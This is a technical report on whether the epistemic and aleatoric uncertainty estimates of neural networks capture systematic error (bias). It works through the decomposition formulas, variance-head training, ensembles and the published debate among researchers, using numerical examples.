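# Whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty estimates capture a model's systematic error

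## How neural networks split their uncertainty in two

Uncertainty quantification estimates how wrong a model's predictions are likely to be. A chemist who uses a neural network to predict a molecule's energy, for example, needs some idea of how far off the prediction might be. Many systems now estimate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, which no further learning would remove, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could in principle fix. The best-known papers on this split have almost 40,000 citations in total, according to *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025).

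People want separate estimates of noise and ignorance because the two call for different responses. Collecting more data may reduce the model's ignorance, but it is mostly a waste of money when noise dominates. Until more data arrives, an operator can pass cases where ignorance dominates to a human, as Gal and Ghahramani (2015) suggested in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* for a post office that sorts letters by zip code. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) discussed a fatal crash in May 2016, in which an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggested that the system might have avoided the crash if it had assigned high uncertainty to that reading. This assumes that the estimate rises when the prediction is wrong. Researchers disagree about whether it does for systematic errors,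 which every retrained copy of the model would repeat, and their disagreement depends on how the two estimates are produced.

### Noise and ignorance

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are older than neural networks. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) traces them to two interpretations of probability, as the stable frequency of an event (aleatoric) and as a degree of belief (epistemic). Writers on modelling later applied the terms to two parts of a model's total uncertainty, and machine learning researchers adopted that usage.

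Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who speaks no Swahili would say fifty-fifty both on whether the coin will land heads or tails and on whether "kichwa" means head or tail. A dictionary would settle the question about the word (epistemic uncertainty), but there is nothing to look up for the coin (aleatoric uncertainty). The two kinds can also occur together. In an example they borrow from weather forecasting, a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% on so little data that the 20% is itself uncertain.

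In the usual setting, supervised learning, a model sees an input x and predicts an outcome y. Nature supplies a true probability of each outcome given the input, written p(y|x). Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in the outcome that remains when p(y|x) is known. Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing p(y|x). (Whether that should include a model's systematic error is one of the things people argue about.)

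Because aleatoric uncertainty is defined "given the input", it depends on which features the input includes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two classes of data points that overlap when described by one feature and separate cleanly once a second is added, so the uncertainty caused by the overlap disappears. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that a die roll is similarly random only for an observer who does not track the die's microscopic state. By contrast, on the standard account of quantum mechanics, no richer description would make radioactive decay predictable. For a model with a fixed set of inputs, the randomness of the die roll and that of the decay both count as aleatoric.

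### From one prediction to a spread of predictions

An ordinary classifier already outputs a probability for each class. A network that predicts a quantity needs an addition, the variance head: a second output, σ², that estimates the noise around the network's own prediction μ. Nobody supplies labels for the noise. The network learns both outputs by minimising, over the training data,

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

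A large error adds less to the loss if σ² is also large, so σ² rises at inputs where the errors stay large. The logarithm stops σ² from rising everywhere. For a given μ, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error around μ. This loss is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one.

A single predicted distribution cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose two weather services each average the forecasts of ten models, and both put the chance of rain at 50%. In the first service, all ten models give 50%. In the second, five give 10% and five give 90%, so the second service has less idea of the true probability. A second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible predictive distributions, captures this difference. A list of model forecasts is the easiest kind to picture, but there are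 others. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) treat second-order distributions as one of the standard representations in *probly*, a software package that implements dozens of uncertainty methods. Four families of methods produce them.

A Bayesian neural network puts a probability distribution over its weights instead of giving them fixed values. The user chooses a prior, often a Gaussian, and Bayes' rule combines it with the training data to give the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data. Each draw from the posterior gives a complete network, and so one predictive distribution, and many draws give the second-order distribution. Practitioners approximate the posterior of a large network because nobody can compute it exactly; its normalising constant requires a sum over every possible setting of the weights. One method, which Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) named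 Bayes by Backprop in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, learns a distribution over the weights by gradient descent. It gives each weight a mean and a variance, which doubles the number of parameters (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2026).

Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step to limit overfitting. Engineers normally disable it after training, but Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout is a form of approximate Bayesian inference, and proposed leaving it on. The user runs the same input through the network many times, with different units switched off on each pass, and treats the outputs as draws from the posterior. Their version for predicting quantities assumed the same noise level for all inputs. Kendall and Gal added a variance head, so each pass returns a mean and a noise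 variance.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, five by default, each trained on the whole training set with different random starting weights and the data in a different order. Giving each network its own resample of the data is an older idea, but it made results worse in the paper's experiments; such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points. The members of a standard deep ensemble therefore differ only in their random seeds.

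Evidential networks need only one run, because a single network outputs the parameters of the second-order distribution directly. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) uses a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. With two classes, it can sit tightly around fifty-fifty or spread over everything from 0 to 100%. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) does the same for quantities, with a distribution over the unknown mean and the unknown noise variance. In both methods, the spread is whatever the training loss has led one network to output, rather than a result of comparing networks.

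All four families remain in use, with uneven results. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, Hofman and colleagues found that deep ensembles clearly beat a single ordinary network at flagging images unlike anything in the training data, while the evidential methods were among the worst. The single network was highly competitive at withholding answers likely to be wrong.

### The two formulas

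Once there is a spread of predictions, two formulas divide it up. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out both. For quantities, the formula is the law of total variance:

total = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

Each member of a set of models predicts a mean and a variance. The members can be the networks of an ensemble, dropout passes or draws from a posterior. The aleatoric estimate is the average of the members' variances, because each variance is the noise that member would still predict if it were the right one. The epistemic estimate is the variance of the members' means. For an evidential network, the same two terms are calculated from its output.

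An ensemble of five networks might predict 10.1, 9.9, 10.0, 10.2 and 9.8 for the same input, with each network's variance head giving 0.25. The aleatoric estimate is the average of the five variances, 0.25. The epistemic estimate is the variance of the five predictions. Their mean is 10.0, and their squared distances from it are 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0.04 and 0.04, which average 0.02. The total variance is 0.27, so the ensemble's prediction is 10.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.52. Over nine tenths of the variance is labelled noise, so a user who trusted these figures would conclude that more training data could hardly improve the prediction.

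For classification the usual measure is entropy, which expresses in bits how unpredictable an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a certain outcome zero. The formula has the same shape:

entropy of the average prediction = average of the members' entropies + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty, and the average entropy is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the mutual information, which measures how much the outcome would reveal, on average, about which member is right. Both weather services have a total of one bit, since both average to 50%. In the service whose ten models all say 50%, each model's entropy is also one bit, so the epistemic term is zero, and a day of rain would not favour any model over the others. In the service split between 10% and 90%, each model's entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the epistemic term is 0.53 bits, and forecasters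 could learn a good deal from a single day's weather about which half to believe.

This makes the epistemic term useful for active learning, in which a model's operator chooses which new data points to label. Depeweg and colleagues tested it on 750 synthetic points in three clusters, with noise that varied from place to place. The epistemic term was high in the gaps between clusters, where data was scarce, while the total uncertainty did not help identify those gaps. They then used each measure to pick new points for 150 rounds and scored the resulting models by log-likelihood on test data, where higher is better. Models trained on points chosen by the epistemic term scored −1.79, compared with −1.92 for the total. On a simulated dynamical system, the scores were 1.18 and 0.57, and on a third task they were nearly equal, at −2.04 and −2.06.

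Kendall and Gal's street-scene model failed to pick out a footpath, and its epistemic estimate was high over that part of the image while its aleatoric estimate was not. They also found that the large datasets common in computer vision remove most epistemic uncertainty, but aleatoric estimates alone were not enough to identify inputs from outside the training data.

The split can therefore be useful. But both formulas use only the members' predictions, not the true values, so neither has a term for an error that all the members share.

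### Where prediction errors come from

To see what such an error is, pick one input and imagine training the same kind of network a thousand times, each time on a newly collected dataset of the same size and with a new random seed. Write down what each network predicts for that input. The thousand predictions form a cloud. The width of the cloud is the variance. The distance from its centre to the truth is the bias, or systematic error. For squared error the pieces add up neatly:

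expected squared error = noise variance + bias² + variance

Averaging the predictions of more networks estimates the centre of their distribution more precisely but does not move it. Researchers who can simulate fresh data sometimes train networks on many simulated datasets and use the spread of predictions as the reference distribution. Others have only one dataset and must estimate that distribution.

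Besides the noise itself, a prediction can go wrong in five ways. The list follows Jiménez and colleagues, with some of the names changed.

- Approximation error is the part of the bias that remains because no model in the chosen class equals the truth. A straight line fitted to a curve misses the bend however much data there is. Statisticians call this condition misspecification, and it can affect the assumed noise as well as the prediction. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, describe a car at a fork in the road: the right output has two peaks, left and right, and a model restricted to a single Gaussian predicts the average of the two and steers between the lanes.
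- Estimation bias is the part of the bias that finite data, regularisation and the training procedure cause, even when the class does contain the truth. Weight decay penalises large weights and so tends to flatten sharp features. Early stopping may end training before the network has fitted them.
- Data variance is how much the prediction changes with a fresh training set.
- Procedural variance is how much it changes with a fresh random seed on the same training set.
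- Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, such as a detector that has drifted out of calibration. More data from the old conditions will not fix it.

Haußmann and colleagues, who use a similar list, warn that its parts are not strictly separable in practice, since a larger dataset can also make training more or less stable. Estimation bias can be negative, because the average of many models can lie outside the class they come from and be closer to the truth than any model in it. Jiménez and colleagues mention decision stumps, trees with a single split, whose average can resemble a larger tree.

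How much each item matters depends on the model. In *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023) treat approximation error as usually negligible for very wide networks, because mathematicians have proved that such networks can represent any continuous function. Kato and colleagues argue that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it, and that the network may need an impractical number of units. The two positions are compatible, because if a good network exists but training reliably misses it, there is little approximation error but substantial estimation bias.

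Huang and colleagues show that averaging m networks divides the procedural variance by m and leaves the data variance unchanged. This is expected because the members of a deep ensemble share a dataset, so their disagreement can reflect only the random seed.

### Terms that clash

The original papers use the same terms for different items on that list, and "model uncertainty" is the least consistent. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) uses it for approximation error alone, whereas Kendall and Gal use it for all epistemic uncertainty.

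| Term | Used by | Meaning there |
|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | Kendall and Gal; Gal and Ghahramani | Uncertainty about the network's weights, equated with epistemic uncertainty |
| Model uncertainty | Haußmann and colleagues | All epistemic uncertainty, including misspecification and shift |
| Model uncertainty | Hüllermeier and Waegeman; *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* | Approximation error |
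| Model uncertainty | Jiménez and colleagues | All bias: approximation error plus estimation bias |
| Approximation uncertainty | Hüllermeier and Waegeman | The gap between the trained model and the best one in its class |
| Approximation error | Kato and colleagues | Variance |

Part of the trouble is that "model" can mean a whole class of functions or one trained member of it, an ambiguity Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn about in a footnote. Physicists use the word in yet another sense. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review written for physicists, suggests that physics and machine learning differ more over what "model" means and what is uncertain than over the aleatoric–epistemic distinction.

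The term "systematic" is also used inconsistently. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give "systematic" as another name for epistemic and "statistical" as another name for aleatoric. Haußmann and colleagues reject this usage. They call uncertainty statistical if it shrinks as data accumulates, so uncertainty due to too little data is both statistical and epistemic, while intrinsic detector noise is systematic and aleatoric.

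From here on, "bias" and "systematic error" both mean the gap between the truth and the average prediction over repeated training. This gap has two parts, "approximation error" and "estimation bias." "Variance" includes both data and procedural variance. "Epistemic uncertainty" means uncertainty from not knowing the true probability, and "epistemic estimate" means the number a method reports for it, which may not match it. The rest of this report uses "model uncertainty" and "approximation uncertainty" only when describing other people's work that uses those terms.

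## The case that systematic error is missing from epistemic uncertainty

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, argued that the epistemic estimate leaves out systematic error and the aleatoric estimate often absorbs it, so both can be wrong. In the version presented at ICML in 2026, Jiménez and colleagues went further and called the usual methods "fundamentally incomplete".

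Whether this omission is a defect depends on what epistemic uncertainty should cover. Jiménez and colleagues include everything that more knowledge could in principle remove, which includes bias. More data, a more flexible network or weaker regularisation may reduce bias, but none of them affects the noise. Haußmann and colleagues likewise count misspecification as epistemic, because correcting the modelling assumptions removes it.

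The strongest part of the case is Jiménez and colleagues' answer to the objection that an epistemic estimate need only measure variance. They point out that, even under this narrower definition, the bias ends up in the aleatoric estimate, which should contain only noise. The split therefore fails however epistemic uncertainty is defined.

### Noise, bias and variance

The argument rests on the formula for expected squared error, which takes only a few lines to derive. At a fixed input, let f be the true average outcome and ŷ the prediction of one trained network. Let m be the average prediction over all the networks that repeated training could produce, with fresh data and fresh random seeds. The gap between a new outcome y and the prediction is then

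y − ŷ = (y − f) + (f − m) + (m − ŷ)

Square both sides and average over new outcomes, training sets and seeds. The three squares become the noise variance, the squared bias and the variance. The cross terms vanish, because the noise in a new outcome averages zero whatever happened in training, m − ŷ averages zero by the definition of m, and f − m is a fixed number. So

expected squared error = σ² + (f − m)² + variance of ŷ

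Squared error scores only a single predicted number. Scoring a whole predicted distribution requires a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a loss that only the true distribution minimises. *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2022) proves that every such rule splits into noise, bias and variance.

The usual loss for classifiers, log loss, shows how. If the true probabilities are p and a trained network predicts q, then

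expected log loss = entropy of p + KL(p, q)

The entropy is the noise, which no predictor can avoid. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the network's excess risk, meaning its expected loss from predicting q when the truth is p, minus the lowest expected loss any predictor could achieve at that input. It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise.

To split the excess risk, take a suitable centre c of the networks' predictions. For log loss this is a geometric mean: average the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, undo the logarithm, and divide by the resulting total, Z, so that the probabilities again sum to one. The average of log q is then log c + log Z, and substituting this into the definition of KL gives

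average KL(p, q) = KL(p, c) − log Z

KL(p, c) is the bias, the distance from the truth, p, to the centre of the predictions, c. The other term, −log Z, does not depend on p, so we can set p equal to c and find that it equals the average of KL(c, q). This is the variance, which measures how widely the networks' predictions scatter around c. Brown and Ali (2024) give a similar proof for all Bregman losses, including log loss and squared error, in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*.

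In the earlier example, the weather service's ten models all put the chance of rain at 50%. If the true chance on some day is 90%, and any retrained model would also predict 50%, the noise is the entropy of a 90% chance, 0.47 bits. The bias is 0.53 bits and the variance is zero, so the expected loss is one bit. The two uncertainty formulas also give a total of one bit, but they count all of it as aleatoric, including the 0.53 bits of bias.

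### Why the spread leaves out a shared error

Adding 2 to every ensemble member's prediction doesn't change the variance of the members' means, but it can raise the bias from 0 to 2.

If the M members of an ensemble each had a fresh dataset and a fresh seed, their spread would on average equal (M − 1)/M of the variance, or four fifths for an ensemble of five. It falls slightly short of the full variance because the formula compares the members with their own mean, not with the true centre m. The spread of a standard deep ensemble contains at most the procedural part of the variance, as *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also points out. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, likewise state that for networks that predict molecular energies, the ensemble's spread is on average no larger than the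 variance and excludes the bias.

This limit applies to ensembles of retrained models. Dropout, approximate posteriors and evidential networks can produce a spread wider than the true variance, for example because the user chose a high dropout rate or a very wide prior. The excess might be as large as the bias, but only by coincidence, since it would come from the settings and not from any comparison with the truth.

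### How a poor fit turns into noise

The variance head does use the true outcomes, through its training loss. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, worked out what it learns from them. With the mean prediction μ held fixed, the learned σ² settles at the average of (y − μ)². Each y is the true mean f plus noise, and if that noise is independent of μ, the cross term vanishes again. The result is

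learned σ² = true noise variance + (f − μ)²

Jiménez and colleagues reuse this derivation and give the result in this form in an appendix. An equation in their main text appears to count the noise twice. The likely cause is a clash of notation, since Zhang and colleagues use y for the noise-free value rather than the observed one.

An ensemble's five members might predict 10.1, 9.9, 10.0, 10.2 and 9.8 where the true mean is 12 and the true noise variance is 0.25, because the networks underfitted the training data in this region. In a deep ensemble, each member has its own variance head, which measures errors around that member's prediction and so learns the noise variance plus the squared gap between the prediction and the true mean. The squared gaps are 3.61, 4.41, 4.00, 3.24 and 4.84, which average 4.02, so the aleatoric estimate is 4.27. The epistemic estimate, which is the variance of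 the five predictions, is still 0.02.

The total, 4.29, is almost equal to the expected squared error of the ensemble's prediction, 4.25, so it works as an error bar. But the split would badly mislead someone using it to decide what to do next, because more than 99% of the total is labeled noise, while about 94% of the actual error comes from a bad fit that a better model could remove. A common rule of thumb, to trust the aleatoric estimate once the epistemic estimate is low, makes this worse because the epistemic estimate here is very low. Jiménez and colleagues reject the rule for this reason. They argue that the aleatoric estimate is meaningful only if the true epistemic uncertainty is low, which can't be inferred from the reported estimate.

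A network can learn the size of its error without correcting it. The usual explanation is that the errors have different signs at neighbouring inputs. If every training outcome in a region were 2 above the prediction, ordinary training would raise the prediction. But when a curve oscillates quickly and the network draws a smooth line through the middle, the points above the line pull it up and the points below pull it down. These pulls cancel while the squared errors add up, so σ² grows and the line stays where it is. Jiménez and colleagues give this explanation for a simulation in which networks modelled the swings of such a curve as noise.

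The loss can also help keep a bad fit in place. The pull of a training point on the mean is (y − μ)/σ², so a large σ² weakens the correction. In the example, a variance of 4.27 instead of 0.25 makes the pull about 17 times weaker. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) describes this as equivalent to sampling the badly fitted points less often, and *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) describes a cycle in which high variance explains away poor means. It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, mostly did not see the problem when they trained networks until the mean had converged. Several researchers have changed the loss or the training schedule to get better means, but Jiménez and colleagues point out that such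 changes reduce the leak only as far as they improve the fit. The formula for the learned variance still holds wherever the mean is wrong.

*Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020), which concerns software agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, deliberately used the learned variance as a warning of model error. This works because a network without the capacity to predict some region well can keep its loss down by raising the variance there. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) covers models that imitate engineering simulations, and the same simulation always gives the same answer. The paper therefore calls the learned residual variance "model discrepancy" and reports it separately from the epistemic term. That label is sensible, because with no noise in the data, the variance can only measure how poorly the model fits.

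Pooling has a similar effect on classifiers, although they have no variance head. Suppose the chance of rain is 90% on half of all days and 10% on the other half, and the inputs distinguish the two kinds of day but the model doesn't. Its best prediction under log loss is 50% every day. The entropy of that prediction is one bit, while the true noise averages 0.47 bits. Entropy is concave, meaning that the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies, so a model that pools different cases in this way can only overstate the noise.

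Systematic error therefore leaks into the aleatoric estimate only under several conditions. There must be training data near the input, the predicted mean must miss those data, and the variance head must be flexible enough to fit the size of the errors. New inputs must also resemble the training inputs, or the learned variance will not carry over to them.

### When the error appears in neither term

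Large networks often fail the second of those conditions because they have enough parameters to fit every training point, including its noise. The residuals y − μ then go to zero, and so does the predicted variance σ². Jordahn and colleagues show that once the residuals are gone, the only remaining gradient term drives σ² down, and this term grows as σ² shrinks. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) describes the same failure. The derivation by Zhang and colleagues does not apply here because it holds the mean fixed while new noise arrives, whereas a network that fits every point has adjusted its mean to the noise.

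The prediction may still be far off between the training points. If the members of an ensemble are off in the same direction, neither the epistemic nor the aleatoric estimate includes that error, and the aleatoric estimate also omits the real noise in the data.

Tolloso and colleagues observed a similar collapse in chemistry. They trained ensembles of ten networks on molecular energies, first on 50,000 values from a method that needs less computation and then on 5,000 from a more accurate one. The calculations are deterministic, so here too the aleatoric estimate can measure only model error. During the second stage, the predicted variance fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of the squared error on unfamiliar molecules and on higher-energy configurations. The calibration error of the aleatoric estimate also rose about a hundredfold on test data similar to the training data. They think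 the variance head probably learned to predict small variances as the training errors shrank, and then did the same for configurations where the errors had not shrunk. For the models they finally evaluated, they stopped the second stage after one to three of its hundred passes, when the validation loss was lowest, which should limit these effects.

Both uncertainty estimates can also miss an error in a region with no training data. The variance head has no residuals to learn from there, so it extrapolates the noise level it learned elsewhere. Ensemble members often disagree in such regions, which raises the epistemic estimate. But their shared architecture and training may lead them all to extrapolate in the same way, and then the epistemic estimate stays low even if their predictions are wrong.

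With the ensemble from before, the possibilities look like this:

| Situation at the input | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate | True expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true mean is 10 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| The true mean is 12; the networks underfit nearby data | 4.27 | 0.02 | 4.25 |
| The true mean is 12; the networks fit every training point and err between them | near 0 | 0.02 | 4.25 |
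| The true mean is 12; there is no training data nearby | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.25 |

The ensemble produces the same numbers whether it is right or extrapolating badly. An error of 2 is nearly four of its reported standard deviations in the extrapolation case and about fourteen in the exact-fit case.

Systematic error can be missing from a classifier's uncertainty estimates in the same way. If every model gives a 99% chance of rain and the true chance is 50%, the reported uncertainty is 0.08 bits, all of it aleatoric, while the expected loss is 3.3 bits. Systematic error raises the aleatoric estimate only when predictions are too cautious, so error from overconfidence appears in neither term.

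Jordahn and colleagues prevent the variance head from collapsing by training the mean first, freezing it, and then fitting the variance on separate data. The mean has not fitted the noise in this data, so the formula of Zhang and colleagues applies again, and the learned variance is the noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean. The total uncertainty then reflects the model's actual error, at least for inputs like those in the held-out data. But the bias, which was previously in neither term, is now in the aleatoric term and still missing from the epistemic one. Jordahn and colleagues acknowledge this, describing such a variance as absorbing the whole prediction error and treating it as aleatoric.

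### Regularisation lowers the spread and adds bias

A class of models broad enough to contain the truth has zero approximation error, but the fitted model is usually still biased because almost everyone regularises.

Suppose an unpenalised estimate of a number θ is right on average but has a variance of 1 across datasets. A weight-decay penalty of suitable strength halves the estimate. This also halves the fluctuations between datasets, so the variance drops to 0.25. But the average estimate changes from θ to θ/2, which creates a squared bias of θ²/4. The model could represent any value of θ, so all of this bias is estimation bias.

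If θ is 1, the penalty reduces the expected squared error from 1 to 0.5, half of it squared bias and half variance. If θ is 3, the penalty raises the error to 2.5, of which 2.25 is squared bias. An epistemic estimate that measured the variance perfectly would be 0.25 in both cases, which is half the true error in the first and a tenth of it in the second. The penalty would have reduced that estimate by three quarters in both cases. A deep ensemble would underestimate the error even more, because this penalised problem has only one solution. Every random seed leads to it, so the members' predictions would not differ at all.

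The same thing happens in a network, though less neatly. Jiménez and colleagues list weight decay, early stopping and dropout as ways to limit how strongly a model responds to chance patterns in its training sample. A sharp feature of the true function that shows up in only a few data points looks much like a chance pattern, so the regulariser smooths away both. Training without any regularisation is hardly an option, because many functions always fit a finite dataset and something has to favour one of them. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a model cannot learn anything from finite data without some bias.

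Brown and Ali make the distinction precise. For a linear model, ordinary least squares has no estimation bias, and adding a ridge penalty (the linear form of weight decay) introduces it. They also show that zero bias does not prove that the model class contains the true function. In a simulation with decision trees, the bias fell to zero beyond a depth of six, even though no single tree could match the true function, because a negative estimation bias cancelled the approximation error. The size of the bias is therefore weak evidence about whether a model is misspecified.

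This argument needs a qualification for Bayesian methods, because an exact posterior with the right prior does account, on average over problems, for the bias that its own regularisation creates. In the example with θ, halving the estimate is what Bayes' rule recommends under a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior variance is then 0.5, which is larger than the estimate's own variance of 0.25. Over many problems with true values drawn from the prior, the average of θ² is 1, so the average squared bias is 0.25, and adding the variance of 0.25 gives exactly 0.5. But on a particular problem where θ is 3, the posterior variance is still 0.5, while the expected squared error is 2.5. And with a neural network, where the prior covers the weights and is often a Gaussian chosen for convenience, few people would claim to know that the prior is right.

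### How far "fundamentally" goes

Part of what Jiménez and colleagues mean by "fundamentally" follows from the algebra. The usual methods measure spread rather than bias, and better approximations or larger ensembles will not make them measure bias. In the abstract of the ICML version, they limit the claim of incompleteness to "widely used second-order decomposition-based approaches", and this narrower claim is hard to dispute, apart from the qualification about exact posteriors.

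The spread may still be a useful sign of bias, because two quantities can differ and still rise and fall together. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models*, found that in ensembles of deep classifiers the squared bias was roughly equal to the variance on the examples the models classified correctly. The algebra doesn't require or rule out this equality in general, but if it held everywhere, a user could double the epistemic estimate to account for the bias as well.

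Jiménez and colleagues also make a bolder claim, that a complete representation of epistemic uncertainty is fundamentally unattainable, because bias is a distance from the true p(y|x), which nobody can observe. But a quantity can be estimated without being observed if the available data carries information about it. Statisticians often estimate the variance over datasets that nobody collected. Held-out outcomes carry information about bias because the average squared error on them includes it. When the noise is known, one can subtract it from that error. In the engineering and chemistry examples the noise is zero, so the whole held-out error is model error. Zhang and colleagues show that one can also recover the noise itself with enough observations inside a small interval, though it is unclear how often real data allows this. Jiménez and colleagues themselves concede that methods which learn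 to predict a model's loss directly are robust to bias, so the limitation applies to a family of methods rather than to the problem itself.

In a reply, *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) tries to identify what a second-order method could still guarantee. Hoarau calls a classifier epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same second-order distribution, the outcome occurs as often as the distribution's mean predicts. The reported variance then equals the expected squared gap between a randomly drawn member's prediction and the observed frequency. Anyone with enough labelled data can test this equality. Hoarau also proves that in such a classifier the spread gives no information about the outcome beyond the mean prediction. The reply presents the two positions as complementary, since the bias prevents epistemic uncertainty from being estimated "globally" but a calibrated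 model can be trusted "locally".

The calibration condition is "local" only in a loose sense, because it concerns averages over groups of inputs, while Hoarau acknowledges that Jiménez and colleagues define bias at each single input. In the earlier example, ten models all forecast a 50% chance of rain every day, when the true chance is 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest. It rains on half of the days with that forecast, so the models meet the condition perfectly with an epistemic uncertainty of zero, even though every forecast is wrong by 40 percentage points. A check on averages would catch errors in the same direction across a whole group of inputs, but not errors that cancel within it.

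In a region with no labelled data, even the averages are unavailable. Many functions fit the training set but differ in that region, so any estimate of the bias there must rest on an assumption, such as smoothness or a prior. The claim that no method can guarantee a complete account of epistemic uncertainty is therefore correct for these inputs, whether or not the method uses a second-order distribution.

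## The case that the split was never meant to contain systematic error

An epistemic estimate that leaves out systematic error is incomplete only if epistemic uncertainty includes such error. Many researchers think it doesn't. Some treat uncertainty as a belief held within a model, and that belief can be wrong. Some reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty that more data would remove, and others think large networks have too little approximation error for the question to matter. Hoarau accepts the omission and looks for a condition under which users can trust the spread anyway.

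### A belief held within a model

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that two terms are too few for all the quantities researchers use them to describe. In widely cited papers, they find four meanings of "aleatoric": the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the evaluation data, the entropy a model would still predict after unlimited data, and the average entropy of the ensemble members' current predictions. "Epistemic" has three meanings: the model's uncertainty about its parameters, how much one more outcome would reduce that uncertainty (the mutual information), and how far the predicted entropy would fall with unlimited data. These seven quantities coincide in special cases but differ in general, and none of them is the gap between the prediction and the truth.

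Their alternative starts from a decision. Someone chooses an action, an outcome follows, and a loss function scores the pair. The uncertainty of a predicted distribution q is the expected loss of the best available action, supposing that outcomes really do follow q:

uncertainty of q = min over actions a of the average loss of a, with outcomes drawn from q

If the action is to name a number and the loss is squared error, the best choice is the mean of q, and the uncertainty is the variance of q. If the action is to state a whole distribution and the loss is log loss, the best choice is q itself, and the uncertainty is the entropy of q. Other decisions lead to other measures. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 1, getting soaked has a loss of 3, and the other two outcomes have no loss. At a 50% chance of rain, the best action is to take the umbrella, with an expected loss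 of 0.5. At 25%, both actions have an expected loss of 0.75, so the 25% forecast is more uncertain for this person.

Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reducible part of the uncertainty as the amount by which it would fall, on average, if the same training method received unlimited new data, and the irreducible part as the rest. The definitions apply to any training method, not only Bayesian ones, but the user has to specify how the new data will be collected. That choice matters when the model class is misspecified. For example, the slope of a straight line fitted to a curve depends on which stretch of the curve the data come from. The model's irreducible uncertainty can therefore depend on the sampling plan, even though the true noise at an input cannot.

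A fall in uncertainty is also different from a fall in error, as three imaginary weather forecasters show. All figures are in bits, and excess risk is the part of expected log loss that a perfect forecaster would avoid.

| Forecast | True chance of rain | Uncertainty now | Uncertainty after unlimited data | Fall in uncertainty | Excess risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day; more data would separate the two kinds of day | 90% or 10%, equally often | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
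| 50% every day; the model class cannot separate them | 90% or 10%, equally often | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 99% every day; more data would correct it | 50% | 0.08 | 1 | −0.92 | 2.33 |

If more data would separate the two kinds of day, uncertainty would fall by the amount of the excess risk. If the model class cannot separate them, the excess risk is just as large, but all of the uncertainty counts as irreducible. More data would remove a large error from the overconfident forecaster's predictions and raise their uncertainty.

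Bickford Smith and colleagues allow for such negative reductions and don't regard them as a failure. They treat a model's uncertainty, its performance and the noise in the data as three separate things. Systematic error affects performance, and nobody can check performance without outside data. They write that a model's uncertainty alone is "not a reliable indicator" of whether to trust the model.

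They also doubt that the mutual information measures how much uncertainty more data could remove. In tests on very simple models that were certain to find the truth eventually, the mutual information could be far from the eventual fall in entropy when data was scarce. In active learning, it still led to better models than total entropy did. They tentatively suggest that this is because active learning looks only a step or so ahead, and the mutual information estimates what the next observation will reveal about the parameters better than it estimates how predictions will change in the long run.

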